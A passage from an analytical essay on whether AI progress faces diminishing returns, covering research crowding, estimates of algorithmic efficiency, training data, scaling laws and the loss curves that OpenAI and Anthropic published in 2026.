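Missing abstracts could have a similar effect, because Lu and colleagues left out papers without them. Their data come from OpenAlex, and *OpenAlex* (2025), a study of that database, found no abstract in 40% of records. IEEE, a major publisher of computer science, supplied no abstracts in 2023 or 2024 to Crossref, one of OpenAlex's sources. According to *More open abstracts?*, Elsevier seems to have had the abstracts of its closed-access articles removed in November 2024. If recent papers are more likely to lack abstracts, fewer nouns will reach the threshold, and ideas will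 seem to die out.

AI-written text is probably a smaller problem. *AI in transplantation* cites an estimate that language models had modified up to 22% of computer-science abstracts. But Bekkerman and colleagues examined 14,484 common words and found that only about a thousand had clearly changed in frequency since 2022, with no abrupt change in the overall variety of vocabulary.

Lu and colleagues found similar cycles in structural biology, after cryo-electron microscopy reached near-atomic resolution and after Google DeepMind developed AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. AlphaFold produced a smaller burst of new ideas than cryo-electron microscopy but a strong rise in active ones. Lu and colleagues suggest it revived research that had nearly stopped. A breakthrough in AI could likewise make old ideas useful again.

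### Longer reference lists and larger teams

In *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, Harrison (2024) looked for signs that the burden of knowledge, the amount researchers must learn before they can contribute, is growing in AI. He examined 5,186 papers published from 1983 to 2023 in 12 long-running AI journals and conferences, and 1,422 papers from the preprint site arXiv with more than 15 citations each. The average numbers of references and co-authors per paper both rose, and they rose faster for the arXiv papers.

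These trends fit the theory, but they could have other causes. One commenter suggested that students now face pressure to publish more papers and collaborate to do so. The commenter also suspected that the number of papers had grown faster than the number of researchers, which would make ideas look easier to find. Harrison conceded that cultural explanations were possible and called the evidence a "weak update" towards a view that was already likely. Harrison could not check whether AI researchers were specializing more or publishing their first papers later in life, which would have tested the theory better.

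Bekkerman and colleagues' figures give more reason for doubt. In computer science, the average reference list grew from 682 words to 1,261 between 2015 and 2025, while the average introduction shrank from 2,141 words to 1,236. This pattern could reflect changing conventions as easily as a heavier burden of knowledge. The number of references per paper has also leveled off recently.

Some economists and sociologists measure how disruptive a paper is by whether later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of this research, includes a study by Van Zutphen that found AI papers became less disruptive in the years up to 2020. AI capabilities have improved very quickly since then, so the decline was evidently a poor predictor of later progress.

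### How crowding differs from fishing out

Jones's growth equation includes the number of researchers but not what they work on, so it gives the same result whether 10,000 people pursue one approach or a hundred different ones. Lu and colleagues argue that this is a mistake, because breakthroughs combine existing ideas. When researchers abandon the alternatives to a winning approach, they leave fewer ideas to combine into the next breakthrough. On this view, the difficulty of making progress depends on how researchers divide themselves among approaches, as well as on how many undiscovered ideas remain.

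Crowding in this sense is worse than the duplicated work that the parameter λ describes, which wastes effort but doesn't make later discoveries harder. Lu and colleagues compare the danger to Tasmania's isolation after rising seas cut it off from Australia. Over thousands of years, its people lost bone tools, fishing and cold-weather clothing. In some models, the cause is a shrinking pool of people to learn from. The AI research community is huge and well connected, but Lu and colleagues think that convergence could shrink its pool of ideas in the same way.

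The argument builds on earlier work by Evans, one of Lu's co-authors, and Chu. Chu and Evans analyzed 90 million papers and found that accepted ideas become harder to challenge as a field publishes more, according to *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*.

If crowding were the main cause of diminishing returns, the difficulty parameter β would rise as the field converged on one approach and fall when someone found a new one. Doubling times might then stay short for years, lengthen quickly as the dominant approach ran out, and shorten again after the next breakthrough. Hiring more people to work on the same approach would do little to prevent the slowdown. If researchers were instead running out of discoveries, research would get harder at a fairly predictable rate, and more researchers could offset it.

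### From papers to capabilities

Counting new nouns does not measure gains in capability, because engineers can double the efficiency of a training method without naming anything, and a new benchmark or product can add a noun without making any AI system better. The main measure would probably miss the transformer, since "transformer" was already an ordinary word in electrical engineering. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with phrases instead of single nouns and got similar results, but counting phrases also measures what researchers write about rather than how much it helps.

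The published record also leaves out much of the research that matters most for capabilities. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) found that companies had developed many of the algorithms behind the leading models. Since then, companies have become more secretive. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes a tougher internal review process at Google DeepMind and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers* (Bratton) cites a 2026 Stanford report, which found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details of their training software. When a company keeps a better training method secret, the publication data omit both the method and the follow-up work it would have inspired.

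Crowding does seem to be happening inside at least one laboratory. Nolan reports that Google DeepMind has organized itself more tightly around its Gemini models and reassigned most of the scientists behind AlphaFold, some of them to Gemini. But several well-known researchers have left to start their own companies. David Silver, who led some of DeepMind's best-known work on reinforcement learning, raised $1.1 billion in his company's first funding round. So investors may support some of the variety that large companies give up.

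Concentrating researchers on one approach can also be efficient. Suppose 10,000 researchers divide evenly among ten approaches, and progress in each approach grows with the square root of the number of people working on it. If all ten are equally promising, moving everyone into one of them cuts total progress by about two-thirds. But the move speeds up progress if that approach is more than about four times as productive as each of the others. Language models may well have been that much better than the alternatives. AI capabilities have advanced faster since 2023 than before, after years of narrowing attention. Growing research input could have hidden some damage from crowding, but the damage has not been enough to slow AI progress.

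Lu and colleagues accept that concentration can be efficient, but they worry about the alternatives that researchers neglect as a result. They are right that a field could benefit from convergence for years and still be worse off for it later. However, that risk may depend more on the number of people working on alternatives than on their share of the field, and that number has probably grown.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, analyzed papers from five leading AI conferences. In 2022, fewer than 340 of 8,733 papers had "language model" among their keywords. By 2025, 3,720 of 19,800 did. The number of papers without that keyword still almost doubled, from about 8,400 to 16,080, although some of them surely used language models. Neural networks were a minority interest for decades before AlexNet, so a fairly small group of researchers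 may be enough to sustain the next approach.

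## Has algorithmic progress kept its pace?

Algorithmic efficiency is still growing several-fold a year by most estimates, and there is no clear sign of a slowdown. This is a challenge for the view that AI's doubling times will lengthen. But experiments suggest that much of the measured gain comes from a few older ideas that work better with more compute, and much of the rest from better training data. The pace may therefore depend on how fast compute grows and training data improves, as well as on how quickly researchers find new algorithms.

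### Two ways to measure efficiency

The simpler method is to choose a capability level and track the least training compute any model has used to reach it. This method needs few assumptions, but companies often keep their training compute secret, so each level may have only a handful of usable models.

With so little data, one odd pair of models can badly distort an estimate. In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. The much more likely explanation is that xAI used more compute than it needed, since a fivefold efficiency gain every month would compound to more than 200 million-fold in a year.

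The other method fits a statistical model to many AI systems at once. *Algorithmic progress in language models* applied it to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, starting from a scaling law, an equation that predicts how well a model will perform from its size and training data:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, and *E* is the part of the loss that no model can eliminate. *N* is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), *D* is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. To account for algorithmic progress, Ho and the other researchers replaced *N* and *D* with "effective" quantities that grow by a fixed percentage every year. A newer model then counts as larger than an older one with the same number of parameters. They fit the growth rates to the data and found that the training compute needed to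 reach a given loss had halved about every eight months.

This method uses far more data but assumes that efficiency grows at a constant rate, so it can't show whether progress is slowing. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Ho acknowledges that this is false and cites an analysis by Parker Whitfill, which found that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

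### From threefold to sixtyfold a year

Halving every eight months means efficiency grows about threefold a year. That estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Estimates that include some later stages of training are usually higher.

In December 2025, Scher used the simpler method to study models released since 2023. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median capability level, and the weighted average across levels was almost 60-fold. According to Epoch AI, Scher's overall judgment was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Ho's best guess in 2026 was tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but thinks it is probably not a coincidence that different approaches all point to rapid progress.

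OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho uses the relationship between pretraining compute and MMLU scores in OpenAI's other models to calculate that efficiency grew twofold to fivefold a year.

The highest estimates measure how quickly developers catch up with a capability that someone has already reached, which is easier than advancing the frontier. One reason is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train, not counting the compute spent on the original. A developer trying to build the world's most capable model has no better model to copy. Scher's estimate is therefore probably higher than the rate at which the frontier would advance on a fixed amount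 of compute.

The threefold estimate has the opposite problem, because it leaves out reasoning models. In 2025 Ho and Arden Berg estimated that the first of these models improved results on benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes this gain as comparable to the one from the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. The comparison somewhat overstates the gain from reasoning models, since they use much more compute to answer each question.

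### The falling price of a fixed score

Customers care less about training compute than about the price of an answer. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

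Across the benchmarks, the cost of reaching a given score fell about 13-fold a year. It fell fastest in mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold, and more slowly on games of skill such as chess, at 7- to 10-fold.

These figures overstate algorithmic progress, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance was falling fivefold to tenfold a year. The rate dropped to about threefold a year when they looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition, and adjusted for falling hardware prices. That figure still applies to running models rather than training them, and the two can improve at different rates.

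Roodman and Bye did find that the cost of matching a particular score falls more slowly over time, from 75-fold a year when a model first reaches that score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the early decline is fast because companies can charge extra for a new capability only briefly, until competitors catch up. The overall decline need not be slowing, since models keep reaching new scores and the cost of matching each one falls quickly at first.

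### Where did the gains come from?

Ho points out that efficiency gains of tenfold a year would compound to almost a millionfold between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 nearly six years later. Both are transformers, and the design changes between them don't look large enough to explain such a gain.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested how much individual changes had contributed to algorithmic progress. They first ran ablation experiments, in which they removed one improvement at a time from a modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. No single improvement reduced the compute needed by as much as a factor of four. A few, such as the Adam optimizer (a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training), reduced it by about half, and most made very little difference.

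The improvements also overlapped. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) reports that the changes separating an early transformer from a modern one should have multiplied to a 3.5-fold gain, but together they produced only a 1.3-fold gain.

With their ablations, Gundlach and the other researchers could explain a gain of less than 10-fold in total. Published estimates for other improvements added less than another factor of 10. The eight-month halving time implies a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, so most of the gain was left unexplained.

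But their ablations used very small models, so they next tested whether some improvements matter more at larger scales. They trained transformers of various sizes alongside LSTMs, the type of network that most language models used before the transformer. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at about 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at about 3×10^16.

The transformer's advantage grows because its loss falls faster as compute increases. For both designs, the part of the loss that training can remove follows a simple formula, where *C* is training compute and *k* and *s* are constants:

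removable loss = k · C^(−s)

The exponent *s* was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. To match a transformer trained with compute *C*, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. An early transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one, so the refinements made since 2017 have roughly the same small effect at every scale tested.

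The researchers identified one other change whose value depends strongly on scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models and relatively little on more data. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that model size and data should grow together, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. Switching to the new balance makes little difference at some smaller scales but gives an almost tenfold gain for the largest models of 2025.

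Gundlach and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, or 14.4 doublings. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 846 and the Chinchilla correction a factor of nearly 10. Together they account for about 13 of those doublings.

### Progress without new algorithms

If this is right, measured efficiency can rise for years without anyone improving an algorithm. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which developers switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then only trained larger transformers until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew tenfold as models got bigger, the statistical method would show a tenfold efficiency gain over those seven years, all of it from one invention and more compute.

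The rate of algorithmic progress depends on the older algorithm used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a transformer with a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the network for each piece of text. If developers kept this design and increased its compute at the historical rate, its efficiency would grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stay at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

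This is a serious problem for the estimate of threefold a year, which compares models of very different sizes, but a smaller one for estimates that track a fixed score. Training the same transformer with more compute would not reduce the minimum compute needed to reach a given score. Scher's estimate and the falling price of a fixed score must therefore reflect other improvements, although these could still depend on growing compute if they come from distilling ever-larger models.

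### From tiny experiments to frontier models

The main weakness of these results is the small scale of the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues ran them all in three days on eight graphics processors. They trained transformers with up to about 10^18 operations and LSTMs with less than 10^17, then extrapolated to models trained with 10^23. Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating".

Over that distance, a small error in the exponents makes a large difference. The November 2026 version of the paper varies the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. The total gain between 2012 and 2023 ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, with a central figure of 3,360-fold, though the main text gives 6,930-fold. But over eleven years, the lowest and highest of these totals amount to about 1.8-fold and 2.6-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes explained most of the gain in every variation.

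The comparison may understate how well LSTMs can perform, because developers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and nobody has put similar effort into large LSTMs. Gundlach and the other researchers acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap. As a precedent, they mention that researchers long thought an older optimizer was much worse than Adam for training transformers, until a 2025 study found that the right settings almost eliminated the difference.

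Other evidence suggests that scale matters even more than they estimated. They treated mixture-of-experts designs as a twofold gain at every scale, but Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, which increased with compute. One found a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations, and the other found a 20-fold gain at 10^20. Because the studies disagree about the size of the gain, they are better evidence that it grows with scale than of how large it is.

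Gundlach and colleagues find that some algorithms gain more from additional compute than others. This general finding is much better supported than the exact share of progress they attribute to two changes, which it would be a mistake to rely on.

### Progress at a fixed size

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach used a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, to estimate progress without growth in model size or data. Contestants race to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss, all using the same dataset and hardware. The organizers have kept detailed records of every winning entry since 2024.

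Contestants have cut the compute required by a factor of roughly 30. Because they started from a design much like the original GPT-2, Gundlach spreads the gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, which gives a 1.6-fold reduction a year. Nearly all of the gain came from needing fewer operations, with better use of the hardware contributing only about 10%.

The contest could overstate progress in larger models, because some winning tricks work only at small sizes and contestants can tailor their methods to its single test. It could also understate that progress, because the rules exclude larger models, better data and later stages of training, which may be where companies make most of their gains.

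### Better data

Beren Millidge argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really better training data. Developers used to train their models on fairly raw web pages. They now filter and process the text much more carefully, pay experts to write new material, and use AI models to generate more. Ho notes that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion. Companies would be unlikely to spend so much on data if it did little to improve their models.

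The most direct test is *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). It took one published recipe for building a model and one public dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models with different combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data reduced the compute needed to reach a given score 12-fold, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one reduced it only 3.7-fold.

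Making both changes improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. That is only slightly more than the gain from data alone and much less than the 44-fold gain that would result if the two effects multiplied. Developers may therefore gain less from a better recipe once they have good data.

The result might be very different at the frontier. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from training only on the best text. A large model can learn from almost everything, and strict filtering means training it repeatedly on the same text. Forethought cites a study which found that, with enough compute, not filtering at all works best. So the benefit of filtering may shrink with scale, even as the transformer's advantage over older designs grows.

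Gundlach doubts that the data themselves improved so much. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, matched the smallest GPT-2 model on one benchmark using about a tenth as much text. But OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, which wastes compute. Gundlach guesses that better data would account for only a two- to fourfold gain in a fair comparison, and that the rest came from using data more sensibly. Counting both would raise the speedrun estimate to about 2.2-fold a year.

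The table compares the main estimates. The two lowest come from controlled experiments, which used small models and left out reasoning and other later stages of training.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | About 3-fold | 8 months |
| Scher | Catching up to an existing capability, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months |
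| Ho's 2026 judgment | All stages of training | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 3.6 months (2 to 12) |
| Roodman and Bye | Price of a fixed score | 13-fold | 3.2 months |
| Gundlach | Small models, fixed data, 2019–2026 | 1.6-fold | 18 months |
| *pretraining progress is mostly data* | Small models, better data and recipes, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 18 months |

Whether the gains come from data or algorithms matters for doubling times, because developers can filter the existing web only so much. *most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a post about Millidge's argument, predicts that progress will disappoint people once data run out between 2028 and 2031. That prediction seems too confident, because developers can also pay people to write new data or have AI models generate it. Nobody has shown publicly how far AI-generated data can replace new human text.

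If companies improve their models by buying billions of dollars' worth of data, that spending should count as research input. Most estimates count only researchers and compute, so they could miss a fast-growing part of the effort and overstate research productivity.

### Is the rate falling?

The table's estimates for the periods before and after 2023 measure different things, so the drop in efficiency's doubling time from eight months to two or three does not by itself show that progress accelerated. A fair comparison has to apply one method to both periods, and hardly any study does.

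Prices come closest to showing whether the pace has held. Roodman and Bye's detailed data cover about three years, but coarser evidence suggests that the price of a given level of performance has fallen at a similar rate since OpenAI fully released GPT-3 in November 2021. Five years without an obvious slowdown is good evidence that the overall pace has held, though changes in competition or profit margins could hide a modest slowdown.

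Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, thinks progress has sped up. In 2025 he guessed that algorithmic efficiency was growing about fourfold a year, compared with 1.68-fold in a study his team had published in 2020. He can see far more of the evidence than outsiders, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that his estimate may involve double counting. When a company adds chips, it often uses each one less efficiently until its engineers fix the resulting problems. If Amodei counts those fixes as algorithmic progress and the new chips as more compute, he counts part of the same improvement twice.

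The core design of language models seems to have improved slowly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that, apart from a properly tuned transformer, better learning algorithms have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. This estimate comes from someone who admits to never having trained a language model, but the ablation experiments also suggest slow improvement.

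Progress may have stayed fast overall because developers kept finding new sources of gains, first in the balance between model size and data, then in data quality and reasoning. This history fits Nintil's comparison of technological progress to opening new mines. A steady trend in total efficiency is less reassuring than it looks, because it could depend on someone finding another large source of gains every few years. Gundlach found the same uneven pattern in the speedrun, where most records were small improvements and a few were large. A year or two without large gains would therefore be weak evidence of a lasting slowdown.

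Even a constant rate is compatible with research getting harder, because research input has grown so fast.

### Would the gains continue without more compute?

Forethought uses Gundlach and colleagues' results to estimate how fast efficiency would have grown if developers had never trained a model with more than 10^18 operations. The gain between 2017 and 2025 would have been 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, so efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Most of the 155-fold gain would have come from the switch to transformers. Without another invention of that size, the doubling time would be much longer.

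This is a good reason to expect slower algorithmic progress if training compute stops growing, and to suspect that published estimates of the returns to research are too high.

However, Ho observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved rapidly over the previous year even though training compute had grown little. Ho thinks better data is a more likely explanation than algorithms that depend on scale. If so, developers could keep improving their models for a while on the hardware they already have.

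Reasoning models are harder to interpret as evidence of algorithmic progress. The reinforcement learning behind them seems to work badly on small models, which rarely solve a problem and so produce few successes to reward. Developers probably could not have gained much from it at GPT-2's size. But once they have enough compute to use the method, they can keep refining it without necessarily needing larger models.

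Forethought suggests that each increase in compute makes a new set of improvements worth finding. If compute stopped growing, researchers could keep working through the current set, but they would get no new ones. Algorithmic progress would then slow gradually, at a rate that depends on how many good ideas remain at today's scale. Researchers cannot learn that number from experiments on small models, and the companies able to experiment on large models publish few of their results.

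## Does each extra unit of compute buy less capability?

Each extra unit of training compute reduces a model's prediction error by less than the unit before it. But a small reduction in error can let a model complete much longer tasks, so the same progress can look like a slowdown when measured by prediction error and like steady exponential growth when measured by task length. These diminishing returns to compute would exist even if researchers found better algorithms as easily as ever.

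### Scaling laws

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported a scaling law in which a language model's loss falls as a power of its training compute. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with small modern transformers, the removable part of the loss was proportional to C^(−0.093), where *C* is training compute. At that rate, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 19% of the remaining removable loss. The table starts with one unit of compute and a removable loss of 1.

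| Compute | Removable loss | Reduction from previous row | Reduction per extra unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – | – |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.0017 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.00014 |
| 10,000 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.00001 |

In each row, an extra unit of compute reduces the loss by about a twelfth as much as in the row above. Each halving of the removable loss requires multiplying compute by about 1,700.

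The philosopher Toby Ord drew attention to these compute requirements in a 2025 essay, *The Scaling Paradox*. He used the 2020 study's exponent of about 0.05, which implies that halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. That exponent is lower partly because it describes the total loss, including the part that no model can remove. With either exponent, loss falls very reliably but very slowly as compute increases.

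A power law does not by itself imply that progress slows over time, because removable loss halves at regular intervals as long as effective compute grows by the same factor each year. If training compute grows fourfold a year, removable loss falls by 12% a year and halves every 5.4 years. If algorithmic efficiency also triples every year, effective compute grows 12-fold a year and the loss halves every three years. In both cases, the yearly reduction shrinks in absolute terms.

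### GPT-4.5

The best-known case of apparently falling gains is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest model yet. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on an interview with its developers, quotes their convention that each whole number in the GPT series meant a 100-fold increase in scale, so the half step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would be a tenfold increase. The developers thought that loss was still falling predictably and that lower loss still made models more intelligent.

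Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60 on their original capability scale, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Their conversion from score to time horizon implies that GPT-4.5's horizon should have been about six times as long as GPT-4's, and GPT-5's about eight times as long as GPT-4.5's. The first gain took two years and a much larger model, while the second took less than six months.

GPT-5 nonetheless used less training compute than GPT-4.5, by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that this was because OpenAI could gain more by spending extra compute on reinforcement learning than on a larger base model. Applying the new methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and compute, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. Epoch AI expected later models to use more compute again.

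GPT-4.5 is good evidence that pretraining had become a worse use of compute than reinforcement learning, but much weaker evidence that pretraining had stopped working. Its sixfold gain in time horizon would be impressive if a better method had not appeared at the same time, although some of that gain must have come from two years of improvements in algorithms and data.

### The cost of reinforcement learning

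Ord doubts that reinforcement learning can keep producing such large gains. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, another 2025 essay, he examined OpenAI's charts of how o1, the company's first reasoning model, performed on competition mathematics. Letting the model use about 100 times as much compute on each problem raised its score from roughly 20% to 80%. Ord estimated that getting the same improvement from more reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times as much training compute.

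Developers can afford increases on that scale only while reinforcement learning is a small part of training. They can instead let models reason for longer, but then they pay for the extra compute every time someone uses the model. Ord has also argued that the cost of completing the longest tasks is rising exponentially, and that the hourly cost of some models is approaching that of a human worker.

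These are serious reasons to expect each method to get more expensive. But the estimate for reinforcement learning comes from one model's results on one kind of problem, and it assumes that the method does not improve. The price of reaching a fixed score has also fallen about 13-fold a year, so a task too expensive for AI one year may be cheap the next.

### The perplexity figures

Until late 2026, outsiders could not see whether the loss of leading models was still falling. Then OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published measurements for the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed that AI developers use them to set shared limits on progress.

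The measure, log-perplexity, is the same as the loss used in scaling laws. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate." Given the first three words, a model assigns some probability to "chocolate" coming next. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of that probability over a whole text. GPT-4o's value of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for the correct next piece of text, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 to about 47%.

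OpenAI tested 13 models on code from its private codebase, which the models could not have memorized from the internet. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that log-perplexity hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's progress in that period therefore came almost entirely from training after pretraining.

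Anthropic responded on December 4 by publishing its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. The table uses the figures in a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), but corrects Fable 5.2's release date from September to November 9. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, so they differ slightly from Epoch AI's.

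| Model | Date | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
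| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the sizes of the two companies' losses can't be compared, because each company used its own data and units. But the curves have different shapes. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by about 0.025 a year from then until Mythos Preview, and by about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the unreleased model. The rate changed much less than in OpenAI's curve, where it changed sevenfold. The last Anthropic figure is a little too high because the unreleased model appears on the curve before the public can use it.

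Neither curve shows directly how much each unit of compute achieves. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute, which OpenAI has not published. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that most Claude models released in 2026 each used less than 10^26 operations, often far less. Kaplan thinks algorithms have improved so quickly that training compute is now a worse guide to capability than loss. But he also says compute may still be the most important resource for AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating data. So a company could get more from each training run but less from each unit of compute it owns.

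Models with almost the same loss can differ in capability. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss between 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, below o1 and o3.

In 2026 the mismatch reversed. OpenAI's loss began falling much faster, but growth in the ECI did not speed up to match. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation, which three METR researchers present only as a hypothesis. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long reasoning, and that improvements in this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes.

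Some of the sudden change in OpenAI's curve could also come from a measurement problem. Ord has raised this possibility, and newer models may do better on the test partly because developers train them on more code. Mowshowitz doubts that the change is an artifact but notes that OpenAI's test set was small.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov analyzes 19 open-weight reasoning models. Among models whose base models predicted code equally well, ECI scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3-point trend for the best open models. Measuring perplexity on ordinary web text instead of code made little difference. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, but it suggests that a forecast based on loss alone could miss half of AI progress.

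### Chess, Go and the weather

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader argument for diminishing returns to compute in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), which criticizes the idea that self-improving AI will rapidly become far more intelligent than people. Thorstad argues in part that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

Thorstad's main evidence is a survey by Thompson and colleagues of five uses of computers: chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and modeling underground oil reservoirs. In each, compute grew exponentially over time, but performance improved only linearly. Thorstad adds that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent in 50 years, which Thorstad finds implausible.

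If this is right, intelligence could grow exponentially only if compute grew faster than exponentially. Thorstad anticipates the objection that the tests measure intelligence imperfectly, and invites critics to name a better measure that has grown exponentially. Thorstad knew of no plausible candidate at the time.

METR published one the following year. Time horizon has grown exponentially since 2019, as has training compute. Thorstad could reasonably object that the length of a software task is not intelligence, but the same objection could also be made to chess ratings, which are an especially poor basis for concluding that gains are merely linear.

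Elo ratings are logarithmic. A 400-point advantage means odds of ten to one, counting a draw as half a win. In the Stockfish data, doubling efficiency added about 100 points, which multiplies the odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8. If compute doubled every two years and each doubling added the same 100 points, the rating would rise by 50 points a year, while the odds would grow exponentially, doubling about every 2.4 years. Both measures describe the same chess program, and its game results give no reason to treat either as the correct one.

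Similarly, the ECI rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute among models built with comparable methods. In the index's formula, adding a fixed number of points multiplies a model's odds of answering a question correctly by a fixed factor. So when compute grows exponentially at a steady rate, the ECI rises linearly and the odds grow exponentially.

Ho and colleagues also give a formula that converts their original capability scale, *C*, into a time horizon in minutes:

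time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The best models improved by 0.55 units a year. The formula converts this linear improvement into a 7.6-fold increase in time horizon each year, or a doubling about every four months. The conversion fits METR's data fairly well, with an R² of 0.85, but it describes only how the two measures have moved together.

A new method can also change how much progress a given amount of compute produces. Epoch AI estimates that the ECI has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

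Thorstad's evidence still supports the narrower conclusion that progress on all these measures has depended on compute multiplying year after year. This matters for forecasts because choosing a scale on which the results look exponential doesn't make the next multiplication cheaper. A commenter on *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's article, replies that progress could accelerate anyway if AI systems' research output grew faster than the difficulty of improving them. That would require AI to do much of the research, whichever scale one chooses.

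### Small errors and long tasks

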